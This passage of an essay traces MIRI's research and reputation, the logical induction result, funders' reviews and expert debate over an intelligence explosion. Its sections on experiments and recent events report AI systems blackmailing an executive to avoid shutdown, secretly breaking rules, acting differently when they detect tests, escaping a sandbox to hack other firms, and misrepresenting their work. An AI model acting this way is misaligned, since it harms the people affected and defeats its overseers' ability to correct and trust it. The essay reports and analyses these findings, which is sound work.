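Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, read a draft and largely agreed. He said the complaints were either correct, especially about the Institute's past competence, or wrong for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that the Institute was already "undergoing comprehensive changes".

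Yudkowsky answered the point about tools in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he thanked Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of a detailed and well-meant critique. He objected that Google Maps is safe because people know what they want from a route and can recognise a bad one, but a superintelligence might recommend a plan for a whole economy, with far more consequences than anyone could check. Its programmers would still have to define a good outcome so that it could rank the plans, which is much of the problem Friendly AI was supposed to solve.

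AI's development since then has supported Karnofsky's engineering claims more than his hopes for safety. The first popular chatbots were tools in his sense, because they wrote an answer and left the user to act on it. A commenter in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* thought both sides had been "fairly wrong", since AI had become surprisingly general without becoming an agent. That judgment is now out of date. Companies have connected the same kind of model to web browsers, email and programming tools, because customers want it to do work as well as give advice.

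Karnofsky had considered that people might choose to build agents in a race for power. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore Friendliness theory. But many people who are neither reckless nor hungry for power just want an agent to fix their software, and they would probably welcome a safer one if it worked equally well.

The Institute changed after the review, although Muehlhauser had begun some of the changes earlier. It sold the Singularity Summit, left rationality training to a separate organisation, and turned to mathematics. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Karnofsky discussing the new plans with the staff, who were running research workshops. Yudkowsky's next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. These changes answered the complaint that the Institute was not doing the work it asked donors to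 fund, but they did not answer doubts about whether the work would help.

### The Agent Foundations programme

In 2014 the organisation, by then called MIRI, published its first research agenda. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) gives a reason for the Institute's old worry about scarce resources. Having more resources helps with nearly any goal, so a machine could seek them without a human desire for power.

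MIRI called the programme Agent Foundations. Its researchers asked how a machine should reason about facts it has not had time to work out, and how it should make decisions when others can predict what it will do. They also studied "corrigibility", which means that a machine lets its makers correct it or switch it off.

Another problem was how a machine could trust an improved version of itself. The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of mathematics capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A machine that acted only on proofs could not prove that its own rules were sound, so it would have trouble approving a successor that reasoned by the same rules.

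Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director, explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for describing claims such as "this program outputs 7". MIRI did not expect real AIs to work by proving theorems. Soares also wrote that his team tried to design a safe AI in theory, assuming, for example, a computer the size of Jupiter. Any problem that remained with that much computing power was a gap in their understanding, which faster chips would not fix.

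### Logical induction

The programme's best-known result concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Most people don't know whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and would sensibly put the chance at about 10%. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because the digit follows logically from the rules of arithmetic, and the theory requires anyone who is certain of the rules to be certain of everything that follows from them. A perfect reasoner could meet that requirement, but a real computer has limited time and needs to make reasonable guesses.

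*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a stock market. For each mathematical statement, traders can buy a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%.

Bad probabilities give traders a way to make money. If shares in "this number is even" trade at 70 cents and shares in "this number is odd" trade at 60 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.30. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 30 cents without knowing anything about the number.

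Traders can also profit from patterns. Suppose the market prices an endless series of statements that very late digits of pi are 7s, and nobody has time to calculate the digits. If about a tenth of them are 7s and every share costs 5 cents, each share will pay 10 cents on average, so a million purchases would earn about $50,000. The trader can limit the possible loss by waiting for old shares to pay out before buying more.

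A market is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trader can win an unlimited amount while keeping its possible losses below a fixed limit. "Efficient" means that the time a trader needs to choose its trades each day grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. The researchers proved that a computer program can produce such a market. Each day it does the following:

1. A separate program searches for proofs and adds any newly proved statements to a list.
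2. The market program combines many trading strategies into a single fund. Strategies further down its list get less money, and it stops any strategy from losing more than its budget.
3. It searches for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. The limit is half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on.
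4. Those prices become the day's probabilities.

The daily limits add up to less than $1, so the fund can never win more than that. Every efficient strategy eventually gets a fixed share of the fund. If any of them could win without limit, the fund could too, so none of them can.

This rule gives the program many other useful properties. If a price swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must eventually settle. The program also learns to give high probabilities to many true statements long before anyone proves them. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) listed twelve requirements that philosophers and mathematicians had proposed for good reasoning of this kind. They designed the program to meet only two, that a computer can run it and that traders cannot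 exploit it, and proved that the other ten follow.

This is a real advance on an old problem, which I. J. Good had written about in 1950. But the program is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues called it "ultimately impractical". They also proved that, for any logical inductor, no formula can give the time it will take to become nearly certain of a provable statement. With such a formula, a computer could identify every unprovable statement by checking which ones the inductor was still not nearly certain of after that time, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no computer can do that.

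A logical inductor also has no goals and does not choose what to think about or do. An engineer who wanted to make a chatbot safer in 2016 could not have used any part of it. The researchers hoped it would be useful in the way Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction had been. No computer can run Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but its basic idea of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning. So far logical induction has had no comparable effect on working AI systems. Companies that built programs to work on unproved mathematics trained neural networks instead.

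### Open Philanthropy's assessment

In 2016 Karnofsky and his colleagues assessed the new research for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. MIRI chose five recent papers and results that it considered noteworthy, favouring work by newer staff at the funder's request. Four technical advisers reviewed the work, along with eight outside reviewers, of whom seven were computer science professors and one was a graduate student. Two of the advisers, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. A programme officer, Daniel Dewey, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

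The funder wanted to know how relevant the agenda was to reducing the risks of advanced AI, and how much progress MIRI had made on it. Its advisers mostly did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, transformed the world within 20 years. The reviewers found most of the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

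Logical induction was one of the five results assessed, but MIRI had not finished writing it up, so only two people reviewed it, and neither came from outside the process. An outside reviewer praised another paper, on computer programs that reason about their own proofs, as work that few computer scientists could do. One reviewer of a different paper wrote that the researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities", but admitted he had not read their papers carefully.

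MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. This may be true, since good mathematicians often pursue intuitions they cannot yet explain. But it leaves donors with no easy way to tell a promising programme from a failing one. Soares thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make a superintelligent machine safe without understanding the principles behind its reasoning. He also thought basic research could influence which kind of AI came first.

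Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, having decided against $1.5 million a year for two years. It was uncertain about its verdict and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as the largest it had received.

A year later the funder gave $3.75 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), the main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Most of the funder's advisers were still sceptical. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records another $2,652,500 over two years but adds no new finding about the research.

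The advisers' warning about deep learning now looks important. Nearly all progress towards general AI since 2016 has come from training large neural networks, whose makers do not understand in detail how they reason. MIRI had hoped for a different kind of machine, but its research did not produce one.

### From secret research to a campaign

MIRI changed direction several times after 2016. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) announced new lines of research alongside Agent Foundations. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described their aim as "deconfusion", or learning to think clearly about a subject that people cannot yet discuss without talking nonsense. MIRI would also keep new results private by default, partly because it feared that some might help others build dangerous machines sooner.

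The secrecy made sense if MIRI was likely to discover something dangerous. But it also removed the best remaining way for outsiders to find mistakes, six years after Karnofsky had complained that the organisation avoided tests of its work. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in the new research to make it the main focus. Because MIRI had published so little of it, outsiders cannot tell whether the ideas were bad, the problems were too hard, or the researchers gave up too soon.

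In January 2024 MIRI said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would concentrate on persuading the public and governments to stop the development of superintelligence. It parted with its Agent Foundations team later that year. Yudkowsky and Soares then made their case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

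1. Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers inside it until it behaves well in training.
2. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, so the machine may end up wanting something that nobody intended.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would have reason to take the resources people need to live, and would be able to do so.
4. People would not get a second chance after the first failure, so nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like current methods.

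The first step is a fair description of how companies make AI. The argument for the second is a comparison with evolution, which shaped humans to have as many surviving children as possible but produced people who use contraception. The comparison shows that a training process can produce unexpected goals. But evolution could not look ahead or notice that anything had gone wrong, whereas engineers can examine an AI and retrain it. The fourth step depends on whether they would notice the problem in time, which is the old dispute about warnings from weaker machines.

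None of this relies on MIRI's theorems, so readers can accept or reject the book's argument whatever they think of logical induction, even if they have never heard of it.

The authors had also come to share much of Karnofsky's pessimism about designing a friendly superintelligence, and concluded that nobody should try until people know far more. In 2026 MIRI is mainly a campaigning and policy organisation. It wants a treaty like the one Yudkowsky defended in his debate with More, with monitoring of the chips and data centres needed to develop superintelligence.

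### MIRI's influence on AI companies

MIRI's ideas and contacts have affected the world much more than its theorems have. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to Peter Thiel, who became one of the company's first major investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

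Altman may have been teasing a critic, and DeepMind's founders might have found another investor. But if Altman was even partly right, the Institute sped up the development of the technology it now wants governments to stop, which by its own standards could outweigh everything else it has done.

Its influence on safety research is easier to welcome. Open Philanthropy found that the Institute was writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were. In a discussion that GiveWell (2011) published, the investor Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, quoted a Google AI developer who had urged his colleagues to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". According to *Practically-A-Book Review*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities had safety teams by 2022, though Yudkowsky expected their solutions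 to fail.

Some people and concepts moved directly from MIRI to the companies. Anthropic discusses corrigibility in its document on how its model Claude should behave. Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher, led a 2019 paper on "deceptive alignment", the feigned good behaviour that Bostrom had warned about. He later joined Anthropic and studied the problem in working models.

Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. The Institute also cannot claim credit for everyone who now worries about AI, because other people reached similar conclusions without its help, as Good had in 1965.

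### What experiments have found

Researchers can now test for some of the behaviour the theorists predicted. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies. In one test, the model managed email for an invented firm, and the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

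The result supports the theorists' claim that a machine with almost any goal may resist being switched off, since it cannot pursue the goal afterwards. It does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers had left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown. In a version that asked the model to consider whether the situation was real, it chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that the situation was a test.

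Other experiments have tried to reduce bad behaviour. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems, reported training models to reason about written rules against deception. Across 26 kinds of test, the share of runs in which OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules or hid information fell from 13% to 0.4%. Engineers could apply this method to an existing product, which they could never do with logical induction.

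But the training also made the models more likely to say in their output that they were being tested, and the researchers found that models misbehaved less when they treated a situation as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognizing tests more often. Even a true failure rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 failures in a million equally tempting situations.

The experimenters have produced measurements and a partial remedy in a few years, while MIRI's programme produced neither. But they had the great advantage of models to experiment on, which did not exist when the Institute began, and some of the experimenters were testing ideas its theorists had helped develop. Neither group has shown how to make a machine safe once it is much more intelligent than the people testing it.

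## Do practising AI researchers now share the theorists' expectations?

In 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-chaired the panel of AI researchers that was sceptical of an intelligence explosion. In September 2026 he and 21 others published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which urges governments to prepare for one. His co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks led to modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The first work they cite is I. J. Good's 1965 paper.

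The theorists make three claims: that AI could be catastrophic, that AI will soon do most AI research, and that an intelligence explosion will follow. Practising AI researchers have accepted the first two much more widely than the third. A researcher can accept one without the others. For example, one might fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus without expecting AI to do research, while another might expect AI to do research but think that progress will stay steady.

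### Hinton, Bengio and the statement of 2023

Hinton used to think that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. In May 2023 he said he no longer believed this, and left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Two months later Bengio told a US Senate committee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take only a few years or decades.

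Hinton's worries have changed since then. According to Fortune (2026), he first warned mainly about malicious users and the loss of human control, but by 2025 he was also predicting mass unemployment, which he blamed on the economic system. He expects AI to catch up with Albert Einstein within about twenty years, but "maybe not in the next few years", and neither this forecast nor his warnings require an intelligence explosion.

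Also in May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement included no date, probability or mechanism, so people with very different fears could agree to it.

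Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that "scientists and experts" had declared AI an existential threat. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, objected that he had made a divided field sound united. Experts disagreed about whether advanced AI would do more harm than good, and about whether it would transform society at all. Fisher and Severini think these disputes depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how technology changes over long periods. Hinton has made a similar point about optimists and pessimists, and attributed his own fears to being "mildly depressed".

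### The letter and the paper of 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, later recorded 1,324. The signatories include Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026).

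The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause. Someone could sign because they thought automated research was likely enough to plan for, without expecting it to lead to an intelligence explosion. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similarly careful terms. Its statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it.

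A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that the world might have to slow AI development to give society time to prepare. The break-in is good evidence that AI agents can be dangerous, but it is not evidence of an intelligence explosion, because the agents did not need to improve themselves to carry it out.

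Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, had long expected that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Chan and colleagues claimed more than the letter's signatories had. They expect AI to automate most AI research, and possibly all of it, within a few years. They are more cautious about an intelligence explosion, writing that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible but that existing systems have not reached the threshold for it. The company employees among them signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

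| | AI could be catastrophic | AI will soon do AI research | An intelligence explosion will follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of May 2023 | Yes | No position | No position |
| Letter of July 2026 | Serious enough to prepare for | Likely enough to plan for | No position |
| Paper of September 2026 | Yes | Most of it within a few years | Possible, but uncertain |

### What surveys have found

A petition lists only people who agree with it, so finding out how common a view is among researchers requires asking some who might not hold it.

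In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When AI Impacts asked another group about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two dates should be close together, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The change of wording moved the forecast by 69 years, so neither date deserves much confidence.

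The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. AI Impacts also described an argument that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. A majority thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct. Support for something like Good's idea was surprisingly high, but AI Impacts had told respondents to assume that AI was already doing the research.

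The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of more than 300 experts, including economists and policy researchers as well as people who build AI. In 2025 the experts gave an average chance of 23% to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI could do years of research in days or weeks, and 28% to one in which AI remained a useful assistant. The rapid scenario also included prize-worthy novels and new cures for cancer, so the 23% is not a forecast of an intelligence explosion alone.

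Interviews give a better idea of why researchers disagree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews.

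Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas for it, and many expected the second to be harder for machines. One company scientist said that "though it is mocked, the term singularity is good", because he could not see past the point at which a machine rapidly improves itself. Vernor Vinge used the word in much the same sense in 1993.

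The sample is small and probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and another ten through personal recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. They asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, but the views of the 157 researchers who were not interviewed are unknown.

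### How much AI research does AI already do?

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI says its systems now routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

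A sceptic in 2023 would not have expected changes this large. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%, and outsiders cannot check those ratings. The amount of code is also an imperfect measure of research, because an AI system can write thousands of lines to test a worthless idea. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems still cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

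More code has not produced a matching increase in progress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's engineers now have trouble reviewing code as fast as its model Claude writes it. The company also estimated that, for its overall progress to double, the gain in staff productivity would have to be "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe".

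Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. If Anthropic's model Mythos has made employees four times as productive, "an order of magnitude larger" means about forty times. The author guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough to double progress, and doubts that Mythos has had a fourfold effect. The two estimates differ by a factor of about eight, even though both sides follow AI research closely.

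Anthropic has nevertheless described a future in which AI develops its successors without people and only computing power limits the pace. According to The Decoder, the company said that whether anyone could solve the alignment problem in those conditions was "something we are least certain about", and that the world should have the option of a pause.

### Is the feedback strong enough for an explosion?

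Chan and colleagues model improvement in AI software with the equation dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The equation then becomes dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), where c is a constant. This has the same form as the simple equation for a runaway, dx/dt = kx^(1+a), with a equal to λ−β.

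Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually state this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which has to be greater than 1. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three branches of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the branches gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which leads to the following forecast:

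1. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every four and a half months.
2. After full automation, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before.
3. Nine doublings would take about 17 months.
4. Progress would then be more than ten times faster than today, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The estimates of r are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so r could easily be below 1 in two of the three branches. If λ were 0.8 and β were 1, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take more than six years.

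Estimates of r from historical data may also be too high. Companies were buying far more computing power throughout the period, and some of the progress credited to better software may have come from the extra chips. Automated researchers would not have that help if the supply of chips stopped growing. Like other equations for runaway growth, the model also predicts infinite progress, here about two months after the ninth doubling, which Chan and colleagues accept is impossible.

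Their estimate of the size of the automated workforce has a similar weakness. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one test, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a researcher a day. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. But those researchers would all need to run experiments on the same limited stock of chips. Chan and colleagues report that, on the available data, an explosion through software alone appears impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though nobody yet knows whether they must.

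*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress is already self-reinforcing. It considers how better algorithms affect both the difficulty of finding the next improvement and AI's ability to help find it. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by 0.3% directly and by another 0.5% through more capable AI. The total of 0.8% is less than 1%, so growth slows unless companies add people or chips. If the total were above 1%, growth would speed up even without more people or chips.

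To compare this condition with real data, they used an index that combines many AI tests into one score. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point, based on how much engineers say AI helps them, is about 9%. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point compounds to a 2.4-fold increase in productivity, and a 15% gain to a fourfold increase.

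Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be growing. Their result is compatible with the forecast by Chan and colleagues, which concerns what would happen once AI did all the research. The estimate of 9% should rise if AI takes over more of the work, but could stop rising if people remain essential for choosing which ideas to pursue.

The two groups define "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of progress compressed into months or less, which could happen during a short burst. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) uses "singularity" for the point when machines begin to speed up their own development, which may already have happened.

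*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), argues that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. The outcome depends largely on how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and even cleverer researchers would have to wait for the training to finish before using it.

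### Who disagrees?

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, took no part in the September paper, as HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes. He expects machines to surpass people eventually and dismisses the fear that they will wipe people out. He thinks large language models cannot surpass people, because predicting text does not teach a machine how the physical world works or how to plan in it. This is a serious objection to forecasts of machines that can do everything, but a weaker one to forecasts of automated AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers.

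The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence, because they fail unpredictably when a problem differs from their training data. Yet in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Unreliable machines can also be dangerous, especially if people trust them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, because after a method is invented, companies still have to build reliable products and people have to reorganise their work around them. Electric motors took about forty years to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control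 of AI by limiting what they allow it to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is strong for hospitals and courts but weaker for AI companies, whose engineers can start using a new model the day they finish training it. In late 2025 the two published a joint article with some forecasters who expected superintelligence within years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a machine that could do everything people can, and that such a machine would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about how likely it was to arrive soon.

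Ramez Naam objected in 2014 that many problems become exponentially harder as they grow. In the new models, this amounts to predicting a high β. If he is right about AI research, r is below 1 and the feedback dies away, no matter how many automated researchers a company runs.

People who study the same data every day can also reach different conclusions. In a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, two of its researchers predicted when economic growth would exceed 5% a year. Matthew Barnett expected it in 10 to 15 years and Ege Erdil in more than 30. Erdil admitted that he had underestimated progress in mathematics and AI companies' revenue growth, and had shortened his forecast as a result.

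Erdil remained cautious because he thought the skills most people share are the hardest to automate. Machines needed about 100,000 times more computing power, or equivalent improvements in software, to get from a club chess player's level to a world champion's. People vary enormously at chess because evolution never selected them for it. Nearly everyone is good at handling objects and adapting plans, which evolution did select for, so a machine has much more to match in those skills. AI agents have since learned to work on research problems for much longer without help, which is some evidence against his view of planning but has little bearing on handling objects.

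### What does the builders' agreement prove?

Hinton, Bengio and the chief scientist of OpenAI take these ideas seriously, which disproves the claim that only outsiders and amateurs do. A critic could make that claim with some justice in 2009.

It is harder to say whether the builders are right, because many of them have money at stake. Fisher and Severini report that the investor Marc Andreessen has accused some pessimists of hoping for regulations that would protect their companies from new competitors. A company that warns of an intelligence explosion also tells investors that its product may soon be enormously powerful. Andreessen himself invests in AI and would gain from lighter regulation. Financial motives are the weakest explanation for the views of Hinton, who left Google before giving his warnings, and Bengio, who has spent most of his career at a university.

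Selection could produce much of the gap between companies and universities. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 researchers expect an intelligence explosion. If 30% of them join AI companies but only 10% of the others do, the companies employ 90 researchers who expect an explosion and 70 who don't. The share who expect one is then 56% at the companies and 25% elsewhere, though nobody has changed their mind or seen new evidence.

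Field and colleagues found pressures on both sides. One participant said that an academic who raised the subject risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Company researchers answered that they had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another. That experience is evidence, and academics have less of it, but it shows only how fast AI has improved while people directed the research and the supply of chips kept growing.

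The supporting studies are not fully independent either. Whitfill helped to produce the estimates of r, the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and a study of whether computing power will limit progress. Tom Davidson, who had defended the intelligence explosion against David Thorstad, co-wrote the September paper. A long list of names and citations may therefore represent fewer separate judgments than it appears to, though a small group of specialists can still be right.

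People who build AI are best placed to judge how much research it does now, because they watch it happen. That gives them no advantage in predicting whether ideas will become harder to find once AI does all the research, since nobody has seen that yet. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports no consensus among experts on whether progress will accelerate or level off. It warns that new data may not settle the question, because each side makes different assumptions about how AI research works.

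Better data would narrow the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also want to know how the companies divide their research budgets between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The companies could release all of this without revealing how their models work.

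## How has the charge of religion shaped later debate about AI?

By 2026 many leading AI researchers took an intelligence explosion seriously, but few of them called it the Singularity. Since about 2014 most people in the field had preferred the terms superintelligence, AI safety or alignment. Critics still made the charge of religion and extended it to new targets, including other critics.

### Why did the movement drop the word "singularity"?

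The Singularity Institute changed its name partly because it had agreed to do so when it sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University in 2012. The change was meant to stop people confusing the two organisations, and the institute might have agreed to it even if nobody had mocked the word "Singularity".

Nick Bostrom's reason for dropping the word "singularity" was much closer to the critics' complaint. In *Superintelligence* he wrote that people used the word in too many confused senses and that it had acquired an almost millenarian aura. He thought those associations had nothing to do with his argument. When George Dvorsky retired the word in 2014, the only reason he gave was that it had too many meanings.

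Amnon Eden, who ran a small London think tank, had co-edited a 2013 book in which critics replied to essays about the Singularity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that careful writers all used "Singularity" to mean a combination of superintelligence, acceleration and a sharp break in history. But they applied the word to two very different futures, one in which machines surpass people and may destroy them, and another in which people merge with their technology and overcome disease and ageing. Ridiculing the second does not address the first, and Eden thought this confusion had helped to discredit the whole subject.

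"Alignment" probably spread because the word also covers problems with today's chatbots. Engineers would have found it useful even if nobody had compared the Singularity to the Rapture.

The claim that the movement changed its vocabulary to hide a religious streak is only a guess. Bostrom gave his reason for the change in a bestselling book, so concealment seems unlikely in his case. A historian could investigate other people's motives by comparing their private letters with their public statements.

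The new words did not end the comparison with religion. The Immanent Frame (2026), a website about religion and public life, published a forum that grew out of a University of Toronto panel on "alignment", a term its editors considered artificially narrow. The word "singularity" has also come back into use. Sam Altman said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived.

### Did the label keep people from discussing the risks?

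Eden thought the label had done serious damage. He complained that people who dismissed worries about AI as "cultish" were denying that the subject deserved a debate. An American think tank had called Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites".

He also accused critics of attacking films instead of arguments. In *The Terminator*, a malevolent machine sends robots to hunt people down. The theorists were mostly worried about a machine that was indifferent to people, and showing that machines will never feel hatred does not address that worry. Eden compared the danger to the extinction of the sea mink, which hunters wiped out although none of them had set out to do so.

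Eden had much less evidence that the label had silenced anyone. He recorded insults, but he did not identify any researcher who kept quiet or any project that lost funding because of them. The subject was also attracting more attention in those years than ever before, partly because Hawking and other famous scientists had spoken up. Better evidence comes from the academic who told interviewers in 2025 that colleagues might deride him as a crackpot, though he is only one person.

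Eden had a stake in the dispute, since his think tank studied the subject and Anders Sandberg sat on its board. He also claimed that experts agreed about the timing of human-level AI much more than the public realised. That is hard to believe given the later AI Impacts survey, in which a change of wording moved the forecast by 69 years.

### Andreessen and the "cult" of AI risk

In June 2023, a week after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the fear of AI as a cult that had attracted rich donors and some real experts, and placed it in a long tradition of millenarian movements.

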